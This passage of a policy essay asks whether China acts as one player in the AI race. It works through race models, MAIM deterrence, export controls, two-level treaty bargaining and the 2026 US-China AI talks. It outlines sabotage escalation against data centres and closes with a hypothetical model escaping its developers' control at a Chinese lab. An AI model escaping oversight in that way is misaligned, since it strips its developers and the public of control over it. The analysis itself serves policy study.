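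Local governments cite the number of filed models as proof of their success. Qian warns that some filings may reflect companies shopping around for subsidies rather than real advances. The filings are also weaker evidence of private initiative, since a company may have filed a model because a district government was paying for filings.

The waste is clearer in data centres. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, by Chinese press estimates, up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. That is a rough upper estimate, and local officials aren't responsible for all of the unused capacity. As Yu describes, Beijing launched a programme in 2022 to move computing to western regions with cheap land and electricity, such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. Some data centres may be idle because of this central decision about where to build. Adding up China's computing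 power can also mislead, because a country can have empty data centres and labs short of chips at the same time if the idle chips are too weak for the labs' work or in the wrong place.

Local and central officials also wanted different things from AI. Bartley cites a 2024 study by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, subtitled *When Beijing's Global Ambitions Meet Local Realities*, which found that local governments favoured AI's economic potential at the expense of Beijing's concern with security, defence and global competition. A city government can tax a company that makes shopping software, but it gains little from a breakthrough in military AI.

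At a national conference on cities in July 2025, Xi criticised reckless local investment and asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He blamed poor coordination for duplication and waste, and complained that ambitious officials avoided responsibility when their projects failed. The 2017 plan and the Party's promotion system had encouraged much the same behaviour.

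### Competition as a method of control

Despite Xi's complaint, China's leaders may be deliberately setting provinces and companies against one another, expecting many to fail and backing the winners. Yu comes close to this view, describing a state that creates the conditions for companies and local governments to compete. Chen and Rithmire likewise describe central targets that "cascade" into local mandates, and Singer and Sheehan think the AI+ initiative began less as a plan than as a rallying cry that let officials everywhere claim support for their own projects.

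Some evidence suggests that the method works. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* that competition between regions for talent and capital has sped up Chinese AI, mainly in consumer services, though their evidence runs only to about 2019. More recently, with Liuzhou's investment and the city's car industry as a customer, UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

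Competition serves the centre when the competitors try different things. Suppose ten cities each back a different approach to a problem, and each approach has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten back the same approach, the chance stays at 20% and the country pays for it ten times. Real cities fall somewhere in between, but a leader who was using competition as a method could accept nine failures out of ten and still object to ten identical computing centres.

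DeepSeek also fits the theory badly. It grew out of a hedge fund, and if Graylin is right that Beijing knew little about its progress before January 2025, then officials didn't pick China's most important AI company as the winner of any contest and can claim at most that they allowed it to develop.

To use competition as a method, Beijing must also be able to end it. The authorities halted Ant's stock market listing with one order to one company. To end a contest among 31 provinces, they would have to identify the wasteful projects among thousands, relying on information from the officials who proposed them. Those officials would also need a reason to stop, such as a promotion system that punished them for an empty data centre built three years earlier. If subsidies and duplicate projects fall in the years after Xi's complaint, that would be good evidence that Beijing controlled the competition.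 If officials merely relabel them, as provinces did with their old AI plans after 2017, then Beijing can't easily stop the competition it started.

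## What changes in AI race models when China is more than one player

Chinese labs compete with one another, whether Beijing planned this or merely allowed it. The number of competitors matters in race models, which are mathematical models of rivals who trade safety for speed to build powerful AI first. Yet models of a race between countries usually have only two players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use two states, arguing that few places have enough computing power and talent. That is a good reason to leave out most other countries, but it doesn't show that a country's labs decide together how careful to be.

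An older model, on which many later ones build, allows any number of players, so an analyst can split China into several players and see how the risk changes.

### Teams that don't know their own strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

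Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5, so its score is 0.2. A weaker rival with a capability of 0.6 can still win by cutting its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ is how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, enough to decide most races when µ is 1 but few when µ is 5.

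In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so Armstrong and colleagues look for a safety level that no team would want to leave if the others kept to it. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − e. The benefit is therefore εse/µ.
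- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety level s when the gain and loss from changing it are equal, which happens at s = µ/(en). If µ is below en, the risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is 0.

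More teams make the race more dangerous because the cost of carelessness shrinks while the benefit doesn't. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field. With µ and e both set at 1, the formula gives these results:

| American teams | Chinese teams | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.83 |

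The values of µ and e are invented, so only the comparisons are meaningful. Splitting China into three teams adds 25 percentage points of risk if America is a single team, but only 8 if America already has three. Treating China as one player is therefore a fairly small mistake for an analyst who models the leading American labs separately, but a much larger one for an analyst who also treats America as one player. At µ = 6 it is not a mistake in either case, because even six teams would take full precautions.

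### How extra teams can lower the risk

The effect of splitting China can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team can then expect to win without reducing safety, so only weaker teams take risks. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if x reaches en − e + 1. The strongest team always wins, so a disaster is possible only when that team's capability is below en − e + 1.

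If µ is below the threshold, the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). Otherwise it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ). With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five has opposite effects at low and high µ:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| µ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| µ = 5 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the threshold is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five, so stronger teams take risks when the field is larger. But the chance that every team falls below the threshold is slightly lower with five teams (0.6⁵, or about 7.8%) than with two (0.3², or 9%). When every team is below the threshold, the best of five also tends to be closer to it than the better of two, so the average risk is 1/6 with five teams and 1/3 with two. The overall risk is therefore about 0.013 with five teams and 0.030 with two. At the same e, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8.

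Nobody has measured µ for AI, so it's unclear from the model whether treating China as several teams raises or lowers the risk. The result also depends on what the teams know about each other. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams then always add risk, because they make a close second more likely.

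Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability and more when they discover they are close. Real labs have partial information about their rivals, since they can test released models but not unreleased ones.

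### The most reckless player

In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team that cuts corners and loses harms nobody. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops this assumption. Every player develops a version of a risky technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions give a player a better chance of winning a prize, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the least restricted version exceeds an unknown threshold.

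Under these rules, two players are usually the worst case. A player with many rivals gains less from loosening its restrictions slightly, because it still has many others to beat. But if it loosens them more than its rivals do, it raises the chance of its own destruction, regardless of how many others would die with it. The result holds as long as the most eager player would refuse a 50–50 bet between winning and catastrophe.

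In Polborn's worked example, the player who values the prize most values it at a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and a small technical advantage matters a lot. In the safest equilibrium, the formula gives a 42% risk of catastrophe with two players, 35% with four and 29% with six. Splitting each country into three players therefore lowers the risk in this example, but raises it from 50% to 83% in the first example from the 2013 model.

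However, the level of restriction depends only on the most reckless player, because the others have to match it or fall behind without making anyone safer. If one of the six players values the prize twice as much as before, the risk rises to 45%, slightly above the figure for the original two. Splitting China therefore makes this race safer only if none of the new players is much keener to win than the China they replace. One easily could be, since a government that mainly wants AI in factories can have a lab such as DeepSeek, whose founder is devoted to building AGI. Polborn's model also always has an equilibrium in which everyone is totally reckless, so even the lower figures assume that the players settle on the best equilibrium.

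### Sharing chips and talent

Splitting China into several teams in the 2013 model also makes China stronger, because each new team draws its own capability from the full range between 0 and µ. One Chinese team beats one American team half the time, but the best of three Chinese teams beats it three times out of four. A real country can't gain strength just because an analyst counts its labs separately. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes capability in this model as a firm's talent, money and other resources. Chinese labs have to share the country's supply of these.

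Dividing China's capability among several labs can raise or lower the risk. Suppose capabilities are public and e = 1, so the leader's safety level equals its lead. If America has one team with a capability of 0.9 and China has one with 0.6, the lead is 0.3 and the risk is 0.7. If China's capability is divided equally among three labs, each has 0.2, so the American lead grows to 0.7 and the risk falls to 0.3. But if China starts at 0.9 and America at 0.3, the risk is 0.4, and the same split produces four equal teams with no lead, which makes disaster certain. The first case is closer to the present, since American labs are ahead.

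Dividing China's capability by three overstates the effect of splitting its chips among three labs. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), a lab with a quarter of another's research computing power advances half as fast when both are at the same capability level. Labs can also learn from one another, especially in China, where many publish their models.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modelling a split that leaves total resources unchanged. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool over more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago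 Harris article (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe.

Extra competitors have opposite effects under Polborn's two sets of assumptions. The version with a fixed pool of resources seems to fit China better, because Chinese labs are short of chips. But all the firms in that version belong to one industry, and it doesn't include governments with different powers over different firms.

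### Enmity, regulators and workers

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other, though they note that a fuller model could vary it. In a race between three American and three Chinese labs, each lab has two rivals at home and three abroad. If nobody knows anyone's capability, each lab's safety depends on its average enmity towards those five rivals. If enmity is 1 between countries and 0 within them, so that a lab doesn't mind losing to a compatriot, the average is 0.6. With µ = 1, the risk is then 0.72, compared with 0.83 when enmity is 1 between all labs.

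The risk is also 0.72 if each government sets one safety level for its three labs and cares only which country wins. Each country is then a single actor in the political scientist's sense, but the risk is still higher than the 0.50 of a race between two teams. This is because each country's best lab is the best of three draws, so the two countries' best labs tend to be closer in capability and a small cut in safety is more likely to decide the race.

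Enmity may also be stronger between labs in the same country than between labs in different countries, since Chinese labs compete with each other for the same engineers, customers and chips. If enmity is 1 within countries and 0.5 between them, the average is 0.7 and the risk is 0.76. If a country's factions have circular preferences, like the three in the voting example, no single value of e describes the country's attitude to losing.

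A regulator makes the race safer if it can observe precautions. Suppose a lab with safety level s faces a penalty of k(1 − s), which is zero for a fully careful lab and k for a lab with no precautions. Lowering safety by ε then adds kε to the lab's penalty, and the equilibrium safety level becomes (µ/e)(1/n + k), up to a maximum of 1. With six labs and µ = e = 1, setting k = 1/3 cuts the risk from 0.83 to 0.50. A penalty in China alone would make Chinese labs more careful but less likely to win, so the risk would depend more on how careful the American labs were.

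*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a cruder penalty. With some probability, others find out that a team has ignored safety, and the team then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. The penalty could represent public anger as well as regulation, but it applies only to carelessness that outsiders can detect. The public can't see how a lab tests an unreleased model.

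Workers are harder to add to the model because the effect depends on whose AI displaces them. With four labs, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 0.50. If a lab loses 0.2 when it succeeds, for instance because it has to compensate displaced workers, but loses nothing when a rival succeeds, winning becomes less attractive and the risk falls to 0.33. If every lab loses 0.2 whichever lab succeeds, the risk rises to 0.60. The reward for beating a rival is unchanged, but a world with working AI is worth less to every lab, so labs have less to lose from a disaster.

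That increase is partly an artefact of this model, in which somebody always builds the AI and the public can't choose to go without it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) deals with workers more directly, but the firms in its model use AI rather than build it. Competition pushes them to automate so much that both workers and owners end up worse off, yet any firm that held back alone would lose out. Neither model includes the possibility that labour protection weakens the race by reducing what Chinese firms will pay for better AI.

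Roussel and colleagues note that their two-state model omits a ruling party that wants to stay in power. They find that a state will pause out of self-interest if it thinks losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough. A party that feared that AI threatened its rule might reach that point sooner than a government concerned only with national wealth. But a party that expected to fall if America won would also value victory more, so adding the party to the model could make a pause more or less likely.

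### A government above several labs

Gan's model has several labs in one country, and each new lab brings its own computing power. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from finishing early but considers only its own share of the danger it creates.

| Labs in the country | Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
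| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure from another group's scenario, so the table is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. In the table, the difference between three labs and four is small compared with the difference between having no common rule and having one that maximises the labs' joint payoff. If only one of three labs adopts that rule, the other two slow down somewhat and the risk falls only to 57%.

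Having a government above the labs therefore matters less than what that government regulates. On 29 September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Even if each lab in the model raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the labs would respond by racing faster. China's algorithm registry and model tests also regulate what systems do and let companies decide how fast to develop them.

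Gan also finds that labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every capability advance immediately, because no lab can then get ahead. China's many open releases partly meet this condition. But they come after a delay, and labs now seem to keep their best models private, so the incentive to race remains.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. Racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and slowing down to let safety catch up is an equilibrium when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends partly on what each firm expects of the other. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest capabilities for a while, because one can build a lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results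 might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, several Chinese labs would give American firms more hidden programmes to worry about, though a single secret state project might be harder to observe than any of them.

None of these models includes several labs and a government in each country. The closest is Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), in which a leading country restrains its labs while a rival six months behind keeps racing. If the leader adopts the common rule from the table, the rival overtakes it after about 14 months. If the leader instead chooses the best slowdown that keeps it ahead, the global risk of catastrophe is 57%, compared with 80% when both countries race. The rival's programme accounts for 33 of those 57 percentage points.

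Gan treats the rival as one player. Splitting it into three labs would change the result, in a direction that depends on how many chips each lab has. If each had as much computing power as the original programme, the split would add sources of danger that the leader can't regulate. If the labs divided the original programme's chips and kept their findings to themselves, each would advance more slowly, and the leader could then slow down further.

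## What the assumption does to deterrence, export controls and agreements

When the leading country in Gan's two-country model slows its own labs, most of the remaining danger comes from the rival's programme, which the leader can't regulate. A government can try to affect a foreign programme by threatening to sabotage it, denying it chips or agreeing limits with the people in charge. A chip shortage slows a lab whoever is in charge, but threats and agreements work only if someone in China can make a decision and get the labs to obey it.

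### A threat that someone has to receive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known plan for deterrence in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang was responsible for the "AI War" advertisement.

A state that builds superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every other country, or keep control and dominate them all. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that foresees this has reason not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

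Rivals would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as getting insiders to tamper with training data. They would then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks, then wider hostilities. The target could bury its data centre, but this would take three to five times as long as normal construction, push the cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, build large data centres away from cities and accept inspections. They also say that only "rational actors" should have AI capable of upsetting the balance.

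Suppose American spies find a Chinese lab close to superintelligence, and Washington threatens to disable the project unless Beijing halts it. The threat works only if China's leaders know or can find out about the project, believe Washington will act, and can make the lab stop. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, an invented figure, the threat has about a 73% chance of success (0.9³). If the leaders have only a 50% chance of knowing what the lab is doing, that falls to about 40%. If three labs are close and each independently has a 73% chance of stopping, the chance that all three stop is about 39%.

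Beijing may not have met the first condition in January 2025, since Graylin reports that it knew little about DeepSeek's progress. It has probably paid closer attention since. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily spot a giant superintelligence project, and if foreign spies can find it, China's own leaders should be able to as well. They stopped Ant's listing, so they could probably stop a training run if they knew where it was. MAIM is therefore more plausible for a few enormous data centres than for an unexpected advance at a small lab.

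Sabotaging a lab's cooling system can stop its training even if Beijing couldn't order the lab to stop. A divided China therefore weakens the threat of sabotage more than sabotage itself, because the threat relies on Beijing to stop the lab. An American president who found that Beijing couldn't do so would have to choose between attacking and backing down.

The covert steps may also fail to deter China's leaders, who may never learn of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that look like ordinary faults, because training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason. Engineers who mistake an attack for a software bug won't report it as an American warning. Even if they suspect sabotage, they may prefer not to tell officials or investors that somebody has broken in.

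Officers can also act without their leaders' approval. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow, and some of Kennedy's advisers took it for a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin. A Chinese hacking unit that broke into an American AI lab for routine spying could cause a similar misreading, because the lab can't easily tell whether an intruder means to copy a model or sabotage it.

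Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sceptical of deterrence. They list preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI and think it especially plausible when a country "will not, or cannot" promise credibly that it won't use AGI to dominate others. Leaders who don't control their labs cannot make that promise credibly. They also doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination, and if it wouldn't, a rival would have less reason to risk a war over it. They still say that "perhaps" carefully designed deterrence could help, alongside cooperation.

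### Did export controls make China more united?

The United States can use export controls to keep Chinese labs short of computing power, which requires no assumption about how China makes decisions. It can also use them to gain leverage for a bargain like the one Amodei proposed, but such a bargain needs a single decision-maker in Beijing.

If Bartley is right about securitisation, export controls based on the assumption that China is centrally directed made that assumption more accurate. The NSCAI, which attributed China's speed to Beijing's plans, recommended technological "choke points" in 2021. In Bartley's account, the export bans that followed drew Beijing's planners further into chips and computing, left provinces less room for their own policies, and put private companies under more pressure to follow the Party's priorities.

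The evidence for cause and effect is mixed. Alongside the export bans, Bartley blames the Innovation and Competition Act, which passed the US Senate in June 2021 but never became law in that form. Beijing was already directing the chip industry long before the controls, issuing national guidelines and setting up a state investment fund in 2014. The fund had about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The last increase was the largest, which fits Bartley's argument. The second round might also have been a response to Washington, because it followed American measures against Huawei, but the first can't have been.

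Comparing different parts of the AI industry supports Bartley better. After October 2022 Beijing tightened its control over the chips that Washington had restricted, and it later began to ration imports. In the same period the CAC relaxed its rule on chatbots, which American export controls affected only indirectly. But China's leaders may have cared more about hardware than chatbots, so the comparison doesn't prove that the export controls caused the difference.

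Export controls can also make China behave more like a single actor without giving Beijing more authority. Tencent planned to buy more Chinese chips because Washington had taken away its better option, though an outsider who saw only those plans might think it was obeying Beijing. This kind of unity would probably disappear if Washington lifted the restrictions, whereas new powers for central planners might last.

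American officials still describe the result as a national choice. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for Nvidia's H200 chip, which he attributed to their efforts to build their own chips. That fits the officials who rationed imports, but Chinese companies wanted more chips than the ration allowed. An analyst who assumes the companies don't want the chips would expect lifting the ration to change little, when it could bring large orders.

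Bartley's effect would make China a stronger competitor in hardware. It would also make China easier to deter or bargain with, because central planners who allocate chips know roughly which labs have them and can threaten to take them away.

### A bargain that nobody carries out

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and must also win over the people at home whose consent or cooperation the deal needs. A side's "win-set" is the set of deals its domestic players would accept. Putnam counted any process needed to endorse or carry out a deal as ratification, so the idea applies to one-party states as well as to countries whose parliaments vote on treaties.

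In an invented example, Washington and Beijing negotiate an AI treaty whose strictness runs from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt).

| Who | What they will accept |
| --- | --- |
| Washington | 5 or stricter |
| China's leaders | Up to 7 |
| Chinese firms and cities that must comply | Up to 4 |

An analyst who treats China as one actor sees an overlap between 5 and 7 and expects a deal, perhaps at 6. China's leaders might well sign it, but every treaty in that range is stricter than the firms and cities will tolerate, so the deal fails in practice. Putnam distinguished governments that break their word on purpose from governments that can't deliver what they promised. If Washington assumes that China is one actor, it will mistake a failure to deliver for deliberate cheating, and may retaliate against leaders who were trying to comply.

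China's leaders can make firms obey a treaty the firms dislike if the expected fine for cheating is at least as large as the profit lost by complying. Suppose a firm loses one unit of profit for each point of strictness above 4, so complying with a treaty of strictness 6 costs it two units. If officials catch a cheating firm with probability p and fine it F, the firm complies when p × F is at least 2. A fine of 4 is enough if officials catch half of all cheats. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be 20, which may be more than the firm can pay. A city can undermine the treaty without openly defying Beijing by helping a local firm avoid detection.

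Domestic resistance can also help a negotiator. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators who plainly can't make a concession often get better terms. Suppose Beijing wants the loosest treaty it can get and proves that its firms and cities will accept nothing above 5.5. The range of possible deals shrinks from 5–7 to 5–5.5, and splitting the difference gives 5.25 instead of 6. This works only if some overlap remains, so there would be no deal if Beijing proved that the limit was 4.

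The tactic of citing domestic constraints suits Washington better than Beijing. An American negotiator can point to the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, or to the House Speaker, who has rejected a moratorium. China's leaders say that the Party leads everything, so their counterparts are less likely to believe them when they say a province won't cooperate.

### How an AI treaty could fail in the provinces

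China's officials would have to do a lot to carry out a strict treaty. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, for example, proposes a 20-year ban on building superintelligence. National regulators, independent of politicians, would license large training runs and could stop projects, withdraw licences and dissolve companies.

China has no independent regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China answers to the Party, as does every other agency that might enforce an AI treaty. That might not matter much while the leaders wanted the treaty to work. The bigger problem is that local governments would do much of the enforcement, and their officials want growth and investment. A city with a successful lab could delay inspections or help the lab pass its safety tests. The lab might also train several models just below the size that requires a licence, some of them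 on smuggled chips, and then combine them into a system that should have needed one.

After Beijing launched a national clean-air plan in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. Compliance improved once the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed local officials. By then, local officials had evaded the plan for years, and an AI treaty might not survive a similar delay.

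Despite these problems, China might comply better than most countries. The crackdown on technology companies showed that Beijing has more power over its firms than almost any other government. Party committees inside many companies and research institutes could also report violations. Civil nuclear power shows that inspection doesn't require independent regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects plants alongside two Chinese agencies under Party-led ministries, and this has mostly worked. But nuclear plants are few, large and mostly state-owned. The biggest AI data centres resemble them in some ways, but a group of engineers combining smaller models does not.

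Power over companies also helps a government that decides to cheat. A united leadership could hide a secret project more easily than a divided one, whose rival agencies and companies might leak it. China's incentive to stay in a treaty may weaken as it learns to make better chips, since other countries could no longer punish it by cutting off supplies. Democracies abandon treaties too. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model of how rivals can preserve deterrence.

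A country can also slow down without a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined American legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before labs could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law wouldn't require anyone in China to agree or comply, but America would stay ahead only if its lead were longer than the wait. Graylin put that lead at two to three months in spring 2026, so one wait could use up nearly all of it, and three successive waits would take six to nine months. Chinese labs that copy American advances would probably slow down somewhat too. Whether America keeps its lead depends on the fastest Chinese lab, not on whether China acts as one.

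### Who speaks for China in the talks with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said such talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Washington could gain that insight even if China's negotiators can't bind Chinese companies.

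Several Chinese bodies have since spoken about the talks.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did or said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 September | He Lifeng, vice-premier | Held the first AI dialogue with Bessent, during trade talks in New York |
| 24 September | Commerce ministry | Said that follow-up would continue under the trade talks |
| 26 September | State Council | Announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
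| 28 September | Foreign ministry | Said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI |
| 19 November | Xi Jinping | Told Trump that AI must always remain under human control |

He Lifeng comes closest to being a single negotiator for China. The commerce ministry's statement, carried by Wallstreetcn (2026), names him and Bessent as the two sides' leads. As a vice-premier, he outranks the ministries, and he once ran the NDRC, which now appears to coordinate AI policy. But the foreign ministry's emphasis is different. 彭 (2026) reports in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* that the ministry's spokesperson welcomed the dialogue with Washington while insisting on the UN's role. The two positions are compatible, though a negotiator who wanted a quick bilateral deal would probably prefer the vice-premier's office.

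Washington's choice of the Treasury to lead on AI safety is equally odd. An American official told Axios that the choice made sense because Bessent already handled relations with China, according to the Chinese outlet Guancha (2026). Both governments have therefore assigned AI to their trade negotiators. Yet they kept American chip export controls, the trade issue that matters most to Chinese labs, off the agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. In Putnam's terms, this removed an offer that might have persuaded Chinese companies to accept stricter limits.

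*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements of the September agreement, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent later said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side has announced any limit on what labs may build.

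Washington has so far been less willing than Beijing to accept rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions on the day they met in Shenzhen. If those are their real preferences, the obstacle in the worked example is on the American side, where the government may want a looser treaty than Beijing would sign. However, Xi's statements are weak evidence of what he would accept until he is asked to restrict a Chinese lab.

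The US and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also differ. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and then, more narrowly, that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. If Xi did agree, he had the authority to do so because he chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, over which He Lifeng has no authority.

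The incident channel would test how well Chinese labs, local governments and the central government work together. As of mid-November, neither Washington nor Beijing had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a model escaped its developers' control at a lab in Hangzhou, the engineers would have to tell officials who might punish them, and the city or province might want to protect its best-known company. If the channel runs through the trade talks, the warning would then have to reach the vice-premier's team before anyone could pass it to Washington. Trump and Xi could agree on who staffs the channel when they meet again in Miami in mid-December, but it would be harder for them to ensure that the lab reports an incident.
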